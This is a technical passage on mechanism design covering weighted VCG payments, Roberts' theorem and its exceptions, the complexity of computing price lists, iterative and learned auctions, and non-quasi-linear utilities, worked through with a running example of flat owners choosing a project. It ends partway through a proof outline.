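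To price an alternative for one agent, let W(j) be her rivals' weighted total for j plus C(j). If her own weight is k, her price is

t(j) = (max W − W(j)) / k

This is the *weighted VCG* payment. With every weight equal to 1 and every constant equal to 0, it reduces to the Clarke payment. Multiplying the agent's net gain by k shows why the rule is truthful:

k × (p(j) − t(j)) = k × p(j) + W(j) − max W

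As with equal weights, the right side is the group's score minus a number she can't affect, so she does best by buying the alternative with the highest score.

An agent with a weight of zero can't influence the choice, so the formula doesn't apply to her. The alternative the others choose is free for her, and every other alternative has an infinite price.

Suppose the three flat owners agree to give double weight to agent 2's willingness to pay, perhaps because she has much less money than the others. The scores are now 12 for the shed, 4 + 14 + 0 = 18 for the garden and 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 for the parking space.

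| | Shed | Garden | Parking space | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 18 | 12 | |
| Agent 1's prices | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2's prices | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 3's prices | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The group builds the garden. Agent 2 pays 4, and the others pay nothing because the group would still have chosen the garden if either were absent. The totals for agent 2's rivals are still 12, 4 and 6, so they still lose 8 when the group builds the garden instead of the shed. But each unit agent 2 reports now counts double, so she needs to add only 4 to offset their loss, and her prices are half what they were. Agent 1's price for the shed rises from 7 to 12 because she would now have to outweigh agent 2's doubled preference for the garden. The garden is worth 11 to the owners and the shed 12, so they give up one unit of total value.

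A constant added to an alternative's score favours that alternative rather than a person. Suppose all weights are 1 again, and the owners add 2 to the garden's score because the neighbours would enjoy looking at it. The garden now wins by 13 to 12.

| Prices for shed, garden and parking space | Without the constant | With 2 added to the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7, 2, 0 | 7, 0, 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 8, 6 | 0, 6, 6 |
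| Agent 3 | 1, 0, 8 | 3, 0, 10 |

The garden becomes 2 cheaper for agents 1 and 2. It was already free for agent 3, so the other two projects become 2 more expensive for her instead. Agent 2 pays 6, and the others pay nothing. For an agent with a weight of 2, the relative change would be only 1, because the formula divides by her weight.

Several earlier examples contain constants. The retailer's $50 activity fee has the same effect on the supplier's prices as adding 50 to the score of the retailer's preferred plan. A project's cost is a negative constant. If the seller of the painting adds 8 to the score of keeping it, the bidder who values it at 10 pays 8 instead of 7, so the constant works as a reserve price. If agent 2 has a weight of 1, every other agent has a weight of 0, and the constants are 0, −5 and 0, then agent 2 is a dictator who faces fixed prices of 0, 5 and 0.

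### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, no other truthful rules exist. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe the result as the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for quasi-linear utility. The theorem concerns deterministic choice rules and has three conditions:

- There are at least three alternatives, and their number is finite.
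- Each agent's value for each alternative can be any real number, whatever her other values are.
- Every alternative wins under some combination of reports.

If some payments make such a rule truthful, then the rule is an affine maximiser with at least one positive weight.

Roberts' theorem excludes many rules that a group might like. Suppose the flat owners want the highest total but also want to protect each other from large losses, so they reject any project that somebody values at least 50 less than her favourite, unless this would reject all three. When each owner's values differ by less than 50, this protected rule chooses the highest total, so an affine maximiser could match it only with equal weights and equal constants. But that affine maximiser always chooses the highest total, even when the protected rule rejects that project because somebody values it 60 less than her favourite.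 The protected rule is therefore not an affine maximiser, and by Roberts' theorem no payments can make it truthful.

The converse can fail when there are ties. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) gives an affine maximiser that isn't truthful. It always chooses one of agent 1's favourites, and if she has several, it picks the one that agent 2 likes least. Agent 2 has zero weight, but she can gain by lying about which one she likes least. Breaking ties in a fixed order prevents this. More generally, agents with zero weight may settle the ties if the rule they use is itself truthful.

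### Why the weights must be constant

The first proof in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, 2009) uses lists of the agents' margins. A margin is how much an agent prefers one alternative to another. For the shed over the garden, the owners' margins are 6, −7 and 2.

1. Suppose the rule chooses the shed, and then every owner's value for the shed rises by more than her value for anything else. The rule must still choose the shed. To see this, change one owner's report at a time and apply weak monotonicity at each step.
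2. It follows that the contest between two alternatives depends on the margins between them. If the shed wins at some list of margins, the garden can't win when every owner's margin for the shed is larger, whatever anybody thinks of the parking space.
3. Margins add up. If one list is enough for the shed to beat the garden and another is enough for the garden to beat the parking space, their sum is enough for the shed to beat the parking space.
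4. Some alternatives may start with an advantage. For each pair, find the smallest margin that lets one alternative beat the other when all agents have the same margin. These numbers supply the constants. After correcting for them, the same lists of margins win for every pair.
5. The sum of two winning lists therefore wins. Half of a winning list wins too. If it lost, the reverse of that half would win, and adding the reversed half to itself would make the reverse of the whole list win. So the average of two winning lists always wins.

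Step 5 makes the set of winning lists convex. The losing lists are its mirror image, so they form a convex set as well, and a flat surface must separate the two. A flat surface through the origin is the set of points where some fixed weighted sum equals zero, and the coefficients of that sum are the agents' weights. Step 1 ensures that none of them is negative. (The steps leave out some details about lists that lie exactly on the boundary.)

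With equal weights, the shed's margins over the garden add up to 1, so the shed wins. Doubling agent 2's weight changes the sum to 6 − 14 + 2 = −6, so the garden wins.

### Only two alternatives

Step 3 needs a third alternative. With only two, a rule can give an agent more influence when she cares more. Marchant and Mishra (2014), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, give an example with two agents. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which they prefer the shed to the garden. The rule builds the shed if

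d₁³ + d₂ ≥ 0

and the garden otherwise. Suppose agent 2 prefers the garden by 8. Agent 1 then gets the shed if she prefers it by at least 2, since 2³ = 8, so the shed must cost her 2 more than the garden. If agent 1 prefers the shed by 3, agent 2 needs a preference of more than 27 to get the garden, and her price for the garden is 27 more than her price for the shed. Each agent's prices depend only on the other's report, and both always have the same best buy, so the rule is truthful. But it isn't an affine maximiser, because no fixed weights can describe it. Agent 1's preference of 2 balances a preference of 8 on the other side, and her preference of 3 balances 27.

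If the group applied this test to every pair of three projects, the results could form a cycle. Suppose agent 1 gains 1 when the group moves from the parking space to the garden and another 1 when it moves from the garden to the shed, while agent 2 loses 1.1 each time. Each move fails the test, because 1³ is less than 1.1. But moving directly from the parking space to the shed gives agent 1 a gain of 2 and agent 2 a loss of 2.2, which passes because 2³ = 8 is more than 2.2. So the parking space beats the garden, the garden beats the shed, and the shed beats the parking space. Fixed weights avoid this because two small gains count as much as one gain of the same total size.

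Marchant and Mishra show that, with two alternatives and unrestricted values, a truthful rule must maximise a weighted total of values if it always respects unanimous preferences and meets a separate consistency requirement, a transitivity condition linking its choices across different sets of reports.

The island residents' rule for their bridge is another truthful rule that isn't an affine maximiser. They build the bridge if both value it at 6 or more, so they build it when their values are 6 and 6, but not when they are 10 and 5 or 5 and 10. Whatever the weights, at least one of the rejected pairs has a higher weighted total than the accepted pair. Majority voting between two projects is also truthful, without any payments, though it ignores how strongly people feel.

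### Limited values and auctions

Three alternatives may not be enough if the designer knows that values lie in a limited range. Mishra and Sen describe a rule for two agents and alternatives a, b and c, with all values between 0 and 1. The rule deducts 1.5 from the agents' total value for a, then chooses the alternative with the highest total, except that it chooses c whenever agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b and agent 2 values b at least 0.5 more than c.

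Suppose agent 1 would gain 0.6 from c instead of b, and agent 2 would lose 0.8. The rule chooses c, although b has the higher total. If the gain were 0.3 and the loss 0.4, the rule would choose b. No single pair of weights and constants produces this pattern, but the rule is truthful. Agent 1 never has to pay more than 0.5 extra for c instead of b, and once she prefers c to b by 0.5, agent 2 can't prevent c from winning.

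The exception causes no trouble because a can't be chosen when it applies, which effectively leaves the group with two alternatives. After the deduction, the total for a is always below 0.5, while agent 1 alone values c at more than 0.5. If values were unlimited, an agent could always value a highly enough for the group to choose it.

Mishra and Sen prove that there are no such exceptions among neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. In their example, a city planner has no preference of her own between an opera house, a school and a park. If there are at least three alternatives and each agent's values can be anything strictly between two limits, every truthful and neutral rule maximises a weighted total without constants. Carbajal and colleagues extend Roberts' theorem to choices from a continuous range, such as how much of a public good to provide, when agents may have any continuous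 valuation.

Auctions fall outside the theorem for a different reason. The proof requires raising an agent's value for one alternative while keeping her values for others low. But a bidder who cares only about what she wins has the same value for every outcome in which she wins nothing. This restriction holds however many outcomes there are.

Suppose the seller squares bidder 1's bid, leaves the other two bids as they are, and gives the painting to the bidder with the highest resulting number. With bids of 10, 7 and 5, bidder 1 wins by 100 to 7. She pays the square root of 7, about 2.65, the lowest bid that would have won. Bidder 2's price for winning would be 100. Nobody can influence her own price, and each bidder wins only when the painting is worth at least that much to her, so the auction is truthful. The choice rule isn't an affine maximiser, because squaring gives bidder 1 an advantage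 when she bids more than 1 and a disadvantage when she bids less.

According to *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010), truthful auction mechanisms outside the VCG family are easy to build, but describing all of them is notoriously hard. A full description would help show what is possible when finding the highest total value takes a computer too long.

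Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, find truthful auctions for identical units that aren't affine maximisers but come as close as one likes to the highest total value. When two bidders compete for two units, these "Triage auctions" are the only truthful ones that always achieve more than half of the highest total and give the same result whether bidders state their values in dollars or in cents. They deduce that a truthful auction for many units can't guarantee more than half if it must also run quickly and its result can't depend on the unit of currency. A fast method can get as close to the highest total as one likes if it doesn't have to be truthful, and VCG reaches that total exactly when there is no time limit.

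### What the designer can still decide

Under Roberts' conditions, a designer chooses weights and constants, and these determine the gaps between all the prices. Doubling every weight and constant doesn't change these gaps, and neither does adding the same number to every constant. For three flat owners and three projects, that leaves two ratios between weights and two differences between constants. Apart from ties, these four numbers determine which project the owners build for every possible set of reports.

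Unless the designer insists on individual rationality and no subsidy, she can also choose the level of each agent's list.

An agent's weight can't depend on what that agent reports. If the flat owners doubled agent 2's weight because she said she was poor, the others would have a reason to say the same. To justify the extra weight, the owners would need evidence of her income from outside the mechanism. Equal weights avoid this problem and, combined with equal constants, are the only choice that always gives the group the highest total value.

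## Computing the payments and publishing the full list

With n agents, computing the payments for the highest-total rule takes n + 1 optimisations, one with everyone's reports and one leaving out each agent in turn. The yard has three agents, so four optimisations are enough to find the payments of 7, 0 and 1.

A full price list also requires the rivals' total for every alternative. The quickest way to get these totals is to add up each column once and subtract each agent's own entry. With three projects and three owners, this takes nine subtractions.

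The full list is much harder to compute when an auction sells several different items. A bidder's list has an entry for every bundle she could win, including nothing, so m items give 2^m entries. Ten items give 1,024 entries and thirty give more than a billion. Each entry also takes more work than a sum, because the auctioneer has to set that bundle aside and find the best way to divide the remaining items among the bidder's rivals.

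Suppose two items, X and Y, are for sale. Bidder 2 values either item at 6 and both at 8. Bidder 3 values X at 2, Y at 3 and both at 4. Bidder 1's list is then as follows.

| Bidder 1 gets | Rivals' highest total from the rest | Her price | Her value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| X and Y | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Each item alone costs her 3, but the pair costs 9, so the auctioneer can't shorten the list by quoting one price per item.

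Even a single optimisation may take too long to compute. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) notes that finding the best allocation in such an auction is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Guaranteeing noticeably more than 1/√m of the highest total is just as hard.

### How much of the list to show

Collecting sealed reports and charging each agent one price takes the least computation. It needs only the n + 1 optimisations, however many bundles there are. But bidder 1 then has to trust that the price of 9 is correct, because she couldn't tell if the auctioneer had looked at her report of 12 and invented a price just below it.

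If the auctioneer publishes an agent's whole price list before opening her report, the agent can see that her report had no effect on the list and check that she got her best buy. She still has to report, because her rivals' lists depend on her values. Publishing the list takes work and also discloses information about the rivals' reports. When agents 1 and 2 owned the yard by themselves, agent 1's prices were 7, 0 and 4. She could subtract each from 7 to recover agent 2's row of 0, 7 and 3. Dobzinski notes the same one-to-one match in auctions with two bidders. With more rivals, an agent learns only how their combined reported value differs between alternatives.

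A compromise is to price only the bundles that a bidder names. In the "XOR" bidding language, which *BundleFlow* describes, a bidder bids on several bundles and can win at most one of them. The auctioneer takes her value for any other bundle to be her highest bid on a named bundle it contains. A bidder who names five bundles out of 150 items needs five prices, plus the zero price for winning nothing. But leaving out a good bundle can reduce both the bidder's gain and the total value. If bidder 1 names X and Y separately but not the pair, she wins X and nets 2 instead of 3, and the total value falls from 12 to 11.

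The auctioneer can help by asking about the bundles that matter most. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) use machine learning to choose the questions. Bidders report what a particular bundle is worth to them and which bundle they would buy at given prices. In experiments, this auction lost as little as a tenth of the value lost by the best earlier auction of this kind, with up to 58% fewer questions.

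### Auctions in rounds

An auctioneer can also announce prices, ask what each bidder would buy, and adjust the prices until the bidders' choices are compatible. Bidders may find this easier than valuing every bundle in advance, and they may not have to reveal all their values. In the painting example, an open auction would have stopped at 7 without revealing that the winner valued the painting at 10.

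In general, the prices have to be both personal and set for whole bundles. Blumrosen and Nisan show that ascending auctions that lack either feature can't always reach the highest total value when bidders may have any valuations. Market-clearing prices may also be too low to determine the Clarke payments.

Suppose a developer would pay 10 for two neighbouring plots but nothing for one alone. Two families each want a different one of these plots and value it at 8. The families should win, and each should pay 10 − 8 = 2. Once the developer's price for the pair reaches 10 and each family's price reaches 5, the market clears, because the developer no longer gains from buying and the families still do. But the first family's payment depends on how much the second family values its plot, and so far the auctioneer knows only that this value is at least 5.

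The auction must therefore continue until each family's price reaches 8. At these prices, the market would also clear if either family were absent, because the developer would buy the pair for 10 and the remaining family would be willing to buy nothing. The seller would collect 16 with everyone present and 10 without the first family. She gives that family the difference of 6 as a discount, so it pays 2.

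*Ascending price Vickrey auctions* (Mishra and Parkes, 2005) proves that an ascending auction must find prices of this kind to reach the VCG outcome. They are called *universal competitive equilibrium* prices, meaning they clear the market both with every bidder present and with any one bidder missing.

Another approach runs a separate set of prices for each missing bidder. Bidders then have to answer questions that affect only somebody else's payment, so they have no reason to answer carefully. Lahaie and Lubin (2026), in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, build auctions that avoid this by using a single set of prices. They tested one on a loan auction constructed from Bank of England bidding statistics. With rising prices, bidders faced roughly a tenth as many questions as in the version with separate sets. The auction took no more rounds than one that cleared the market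 without finding the Clarke payments.

A coordinator can also use rounds only to find the best plan. In Bergemann and colleagues' system for a retailer and its supplier, the coordinator sends each firm prices and a proposed delivery plan. Each firm replies with the plan it prefers, taking into account how far that plan departs from the proposal, and the coordinator updates both the prices and the proposal. If the firms' utilities are concave, which roughly means that each further change in the same direction brings less benefit, the replies converge on the best plan. The coordinator then repeats the process, leaving out one firm at a time, to find the payments.

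Rounds weaken the guarantee that truthful answers are best, though. A rival who sees a bidder's first answer can react to it, for example by bidding aggressively only if she showed strong interest. She might then do better by hiding her interest. Truthful answers are still best as long as each rival's answers are consistent with some valuation, and auctioneers can use *activity rules* to reject answers that are not.

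*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) considers bidders with gross substitutes valuations, for whom VCG in rounds can find the best allocation with a manageable amount of communication. It shows that if honesty must be each bidder's best strategy however the others react, no deterministic auction with a similar amount of communication can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest total value as the number of items grows.

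### Why shortcuts break truthfulness

When exact optimisation is too slow, a group might use a good approximation and still calculate the payments in the usual way. Suppose it picks the alternative with the highest single bid. Each agent then pays what her rivals would have got under the same rule without her, minus what they get now.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
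| Agent 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| Total for agent 2's rivals | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Agent 2's prices | 0 | −4 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, the highest bid is agent 1's 10, so the group chooses a. Agent 2 pays nothing and gets nothing of value. If she bids 11 for b instead, the group chooses b. Her rivals would have had 10 without her and now have 14, so she receives 4. She also gets an alternative worth 7 to her, so she gains 11 by lying.

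A negative price means the Clarke list is wrong, because no alternative can give the rivals more than their highest possible total. Here the shortcut, run without agent 2, chose a and missed the total of 14 available from b.

Correcting that number doesn't solve the problem. With 14 as the starting point, her prices become 4, 0 and 14. If she is honest, she pays 4 for something worthless to her, and if she lies, she gets b for free. She still gains 11 by lying, because the group still doesn't choose the best buy on her list.

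Her gain of 11 equals the increase in the group's total, from 10 to 21. Nisan and Ronen prove that the two are always equal with payments of this form, because an agent's net gain is still the group's total minus a number she can't affect. She therefore lies only when the lie leads the shortcut to an alternative with a higher total.

This can be harmful because several agents may try it at once. Nisan and Ronen describe an auction that gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. Alice can win by bidding just below Bob. Bob then wants to bid below Alice, and in the end Carol might win, though she values the item least.

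Nisan and Ronen suggest giving agents a second chance. Along with her reported values, each agent may submit an appeal, which gives different inputs for the shortcut. The mechanism tries these too and keeps the result with the highest total reported value. Agent 2 could report 7 for b and use her appeal to have the shortcut run as if she had bid 11. The mechanism would then find b without her having to lie. This doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy, but an agent who knows of a useful lie can put it in her appeal instead of her report.

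### Fixing the options in advance

A stricter repair restores full truthfulness. Before reading any reports, the designer picks a smaller set of alternatives, and then optimises exactly within it. Computer scientists call such a mechanism *maximal-in-range*. It is VCG with fewer alternatives, so the earlier proof still applies. If the group above had agreed to consider only a and c, it would choose a, and no bid from agent 2 could get her b. The group would lose 11 in total value, but she would have no reason to lie.

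The designer must fix the set before seeing the reports, because otherwise an agent could add or remove options on her own list. Nisan and Ronen also prove that in auctions of several items, this is essentially the only way to make payments of this form truthful.

The simplest restricted set for an auction allows only allocations that give all the items to one bidder. With n bidders and m items, this guarantees at least 1/n or 1/m of the highest total, whichever is larger. But if ten bidders each want a different item and value it at 1, the auction achieves a total of 1 out of a possible 10, because the winner also gets nine items that only other bidders want. Nisan and Ronen show that every truthful mechanism of this kind that falls short of the optimum sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

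Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, work out how good a fixed set can be. An earlier method divides the items into chunks and never splits them, so with twelve items in three chunks, a bidder can win only 8 different bundles instead of 4,096. Qiu and Weinberg allow many different divisions, so that any small group of important items is likely to be in separate chunks in at least one division.

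With a manageable amount of communication, their method guarantees a fraction of the highest total on the order of (log m)/m, and they prove that no fixed set can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A method that needn't be truthful can guarantee about 1/√m.

Randomising can also help. For auctions of identical units, *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) cites a fast method that optimises over a fixed set of lotteries and gets arbitrarily close to the highest total. Deterministic methods of this kind had guaranteed only half of that total.

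*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) applies the repair to social media feeds. People are more likely to click on an advertisement for hiking boots if it follows a friend's post about a hike, so the platform has to arrange advertisements and posts together. There are already about 20 trillion ways to choose 2 of 10 advertisements and 8 of 20 posts and put them in order.

A neural network proposes a small set of feeds using information about the user, the posts and the advertisements, but not the bids. The platform then picks the feed with the highest total from that set and charges the Clarke payments for it. Training rewards the network for the best feed in its set under various random bids, so it learns to propose feeds that suit different bids. In simulations, this method produced more total value than earlier systems, under which advertisers could misreport to raise their net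 gain by more than 10%.

### How many lists an agent might face

One way to measure the complexity of a price list is by its length, but Dobzinski instead counts the different lists an agent might face. A mechanism's *taxation complexity* is the number of bits needed to specify which list an agent faces, for the agent with the most possible lists. If the flat owners always build the shed, each has only one possible list, so the taxation complexity is zero. In an auction of one item with whole-number bids from 0 to 1,023, a bidder's price for winning can take 1,024 values, so the taxation complexity is 10 bits.

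Dobzinski shows that when bidders may have a rich enough variety of valuations, taxation complexity roughly equals *communication complexity*, the number of bits the bidders must exchange to settle who gets what and what each pays. Taxation complexity never exceeds communication complexity if bidders may have any valuation under which extra items do no harm. The same holds if they may have any *subadditive* valuation, under which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

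In the other direction, two bidders can each tell the other which price list the other faces, and each then announces her best buy. This takes little more communication than naming the two lists, if ties are easy to break. With three or more bidders, no single rival knows the whole list, so the price of a given bundle must also be easy to find. If either condition fails, the communication required can be exponentially larger than the taxation complexity.

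With two bidders under VCG, gross substitutes valuations are an exception because settling the outcome takes far fewer bits than publishing the full price lists. Each valuation of one bidder gives the other a different price list, and there are so many of these valuations that specifying a list takes exponentially many bits. But the bidders can find their best buys without learning the full lists.

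### When payments cost more than the decision

Finding the payments can be far harder than finding the outcome. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, give an example with two people. Alice's private number determines all her values. Bob doesn't care about the outcome, but his private number determines the points at which the chosen outcome changes as Alice's number rises.

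To find the outcome, Alice sends her number, and Bob looks up the alternative and announces it. But Alice's payment depends on all the switching points below her number, since each one fixes a price gap. Bob's number can describe so many patterns of switching points, each with a different payment, that stating the payment may take exponentially more bits than finding the outcome. In one version, Alice and Bob need 42 bits to find the outcome and more than a million to find the payment.

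Dobzinski and Ron show that the same can happen in an auction of identical units that always achieves the highest total value. Counting n + 1 optimisations can therefore understate the computation needed, because the numbers may be very long. The problem is limited when there are few alternatives, as in the yard. If the possible valuations form a convex domain, a random payment that is correct on average also takes much less computation, though honesty is then optimal only on average over the random draw.

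The hard part of computing a single entry on a price list is finding out whether any report by the agent could get her that alternative. Dobzinski and Ron prove that if this is easy, calculating the price is easy too.

### What truthfulness costs with three bidders

Researchers have also used price lists to prove that truthful auctions must sometimes do worse than other methods. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* considers three bidders who are either subadditive or *single-minded* (wanting one particular bundle and nothing less). No deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than about 0.366 of the highest total unless the bidders exchange exponentially many bits. A method that needn't be truthful can guarantee half of it with far fewer bits.

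The number 0.366 comes from a dilemma in setting one price. Suppose a single-minded bidder wants bundle S, and the other two bidders could get at most c from all the items. Her price p for S can depend only on what those two report.

1. If her value is just above p, she buys S. The remaining items may be almost worthless to the other two, so the total is about p when it could have been c.
2. If her value is just below p, she doesn't buy. The other two might have got the full c from the remaining items, which would have made the best total c + p. But finding a division worth more than c/2 to them takes exponentially many bits, so the auction may achieve only c/2.

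The auction can't guarantee more than the smaller of p/c and (c/2)/(c + p). Raising p increases the first fraction and decreases the second, so the best p makes them equal. Setting x = p/c gives 2x² + 2x = 1, so x = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The full proof requires constructing valuations for which a moderate amount of communication can't reveal which case applies.

The gap persists with more bidders, provided their number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, show that the gap doesn't extend much beyond that number. With enough bidders, even methods that needn't be truthful can't guarantee much more than a third, which is below 0.366.

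The question is wide open only for subadditive bidders. Methods that needn't be truthful guarantee half the highest total. The best known deterministic truthful auctions guarantee a fraction that shrinks roughly like 1/√m, but nobody has proved that truthful auctions can't do better.

### Optimising the lists directly

Some designers search for the price lists directly instead of starting with a choice rule, usually to raise as much revenue as possible. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) gives each bidder her own neural network, which computes her prices from her rivals' values. Each training step draws thousands of random values for her and adjusts the prices based on the results.

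It is again difficult to keep the bidders' choices compatible. If two bidders both pick a list entry that includes the same item, giving each of them the item with probability one half would break truthfulness, as *GemNet* explains. The first bidder's chance of getting the item would then depend on the second bidder's choice. That choice depends on the second bidder's prices, which depend on the first bidder's report, so the first bidder could influence her own list.

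GemNet instead penalises clashes during training, then adjusts prices to remove any that remain. This always works because, in the worst case, the adjustments raise prices until a bidder prefers to buy nothing. They include a safety margin that also prevents clashes at values between grid points. GemNet handles up to 8 bidders and 10 items, and it earned more than learned affine maximisers in every setting tested.

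With a single bidder, no one else's choice can conflict with theirs, and BundleFlow can handle 150 items. It avoids listing all 2^150 bundles by offering a limited number of options, each a lottery over a few bundles at a single price. In auctions with 50 to 150 items, it earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much revenue as simpler truthful methods. Replacing the lotteries with fixed bundles cut its revenue by up to 52.7%.

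*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates upper limits on the revenue of any truthful auction. GemNet's revenue is within 1.8% of the limit for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items. Training an older system, RegretNet, reduces bidders' gains from lying but doesn't eliminate them. RegretNet's calculated revenue can exceed the limit only because the calculation assumes honest bids from people who could gain by lying.

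## When willingness to pay depends on how much is already being paid

Every price list so far has relied on quasi-linear utility, which means that the extra amount an agent would pay for the shed instead of the garden doesn't depend on what the garden costs her. Suppose instead that agent 1 has the following utilities, where z is her payment.

| | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
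| Agent 1's utility | 10 − z | 6 − 2z | −z |

Each unit she pays for the garden hurts her twice as much as a unit paid for either of the others, perhaps because she would have to pay for the garden now, when she is short of cash, while the other projects would start next year. Getting her worst alternative, the parking space, for free is worth zero to her, so her willingness to pay is 10 for the shed, 3 for the garden and 0 for the parking space.

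Now let her face a single quasi-linear rival, under the Clarke rule applied to willingness to pay.

| Rival's values | Agent 1's prices | Her utility at those prices | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 6, −5 | Garden |
| 0, 5, 7 | 7, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | Shed |

If she reports honestly, the shed wins against either rival, with a total of 10 against 8 for the garden. Against the first rival, she would do better to report 6 for the garden instead of 3. The garden would then win by 11 to 10, and she would get it for free. Against the second rival, the same report would also get her the garden, but she would pay 2 and end up 1 worse off than if she had reported honestly.

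The shed costs her 5 more than the garden in both cases. As long as the parking space can't win, the rule gives her the shed if her reported difference is more than 5 and the garden if it is less. She wants the garden in one case and the shed in the other, so no single report gets her what she wants in both. To report well, she would have to guess what her rival will report.

Suppose the garden costs her z, and let d be the most extra she would pay for the shed. Then 10 − (z + d) = 6 − 2z, so d = 4 + z. She would pay 4 extra when the garden is free, 6 when it costs 2, and 7 when it costs 3, the most she would pay for the garden. Her report of 10, 3 and 0 records only the 7.

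### Parallel utilities

The Clarke rule doesn't need utility to be a straight line in money. It needs the extra payment to stay constant, and Ma and colleagues call a utility *parallel* if it has this property over the range that matters. If an agent likes a at least as much as b when both are free, the condition is

u(a, z + p(a) − p(b)) = u(b, z) for every z from 0 to p(b)

The curves for different alternatives are then sideways shifts of one another on a graph with payment on the horizontal axis. They can have any shape at negative payments, or at payments so high that she would rather have her worst alternative for free. A truthful mechanism that is individually rational and pays no subsidies never assigns an honest agent such a payment.

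An agent who cares twice as much about money under every alternative causes no difficulty. If her utilities are 20 − 2z, 8 − 2z and −2z, her willingness to pay is 10, 4 and 0, and she would pay 6 more for the shed than for the garden however much she is already paying.

Risk aversion needn't cause difficulty either. Suppose an agent's utility is G(v(a) − z), where G is an increasing function that flattens out as she becomes better off. She is still indifferent between two alternatives exactly when value minus payment is the same for both, even though her utility isn't quasi-linear. The shape of G affects which gambles she would accept, but not how she ranks sure outcomes. Every parallel utility has this form over the relevant range, with willingness to pay in place of value, because each alternative's utility curve can be slid sideways onto the curve of her favourite.

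The truthfulness proof therefore extends easily. One alternative on her Clarke list is free, so she never wants one that costs more than her willingness to pay. Among the alternatives that don't, she prefers the one with the largest p(j) − t(j), which is again the group's total minus a number she can't affect. Ma and colleagues prove that the weighted versions of the rule are also truthful, individually rational and free of subsidies on parallel utilities.

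Ordinary income effects usually aren't parallel. Suppose an agent has 100 units of money, and her utility is the square root of what she has left plus 2 for the shed, 1 for the garden or 0 for the parking space. She would pay up to 36 for the shed and 19 for the garden, a difference of 17. But if the garden were free, she would pay up to 19 to have the shed instead, because she would not yet have spent anything. Income effects also aren't parallel for Tideman and Tullock's voter, who would pay less for two moves together than for the two separately.

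### The general price formula for two agents

With one quasi-linear rival, an agent's price for an alternative is what the rival would pay to have her own favourite instead. In their 2016 paper, Ma and colleagues give a version that doesn't assume quasi-linear utility. If u is the rival's utility, the price t(j) is the solution of

u(rival's favourite, t(j)) = u(j, 0)

This price is the charge at which the rival is indifferent between paying it for her favourite and getting j for free. Ma and colleagues consider two-agent mechanisms that are truthful, individually rational, free of subsidies and deterministic except for ties. They show that such a mechanism must use these prices if it also treats agents alike and alternatives alike, and if it selects any favourite the agents share and charges them nothing for it.

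The formula gives the Clarke prices for parallel utilities, but not for agent 1's. She gets a utility of 6 from either a free garden or the shed at a payment of 4, so the formula sets her rival's price for the garden at 4. Based on willingness to pay, that price would be 10 − 3 = 7. The rival's full price list is 0, 4 and 10 by the formula, and 0, 7 and 10 by willingness to pay.

| Rival's values | Agent 1 wants | Rival wants at 0, 7, 10 | Rival wants at 0, 4, 10 |
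|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 0 | Garden | Shed | Garden |
| 0, 5, 7 | Shed | Shed | Garden |

The new prices work in the first case but fail in the second. Since the formula allows no other prices, no mechanism can have all the properties in question if agents can have a utility like agent 1's as well as any quasi-linear one. The 2016 paper proves this for every utility that isn't parallel, by choosing a quasi-linear rival who barely prefers one alternative at her prices while the other agent prefers a different one.

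### Only dictatorships remain

The requirement to treat agents alike excludes dictatorships from the start, and one might hope that dropping it would allow some reasonable compromise. The main theorem of the 2018 paper by Ma and colleagues shows that it allows only dictatorships. It covers any number of agents, n, under three conditions:

- There are at least three alternatives.
- Each agent's possible utilities include an unrestricted parallel domain, which means a set of parallel utilities that covers every possible row of willingness to pay. The set of all quasi-linear utilities is one example.
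- At least n − 1 agents have some possible utility that isn't parallel.

When willingness to pay can depend on how much is already being paid, every deterministic mechanism that is truthful, individually rational and subsidy-free, and that can choose every alternative, is a fixed-price dictatorship. Others can influence the outcome only when the dictator is indifferent.

The theorem applies even if the designer considers only one non-parallel utility possible for each agent. No agent needs to actually have such a utility.

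Agent 1's utilities from the earlier example supply the numbers for the central step of the proof:

1. Consider only parallel reports. On these, the mechanism keeps all its properties, and Roberts' theorem still applies, with willingness to pay in place of values. The mechanism is therefore an affine maximiser with weighted Clarke prices.
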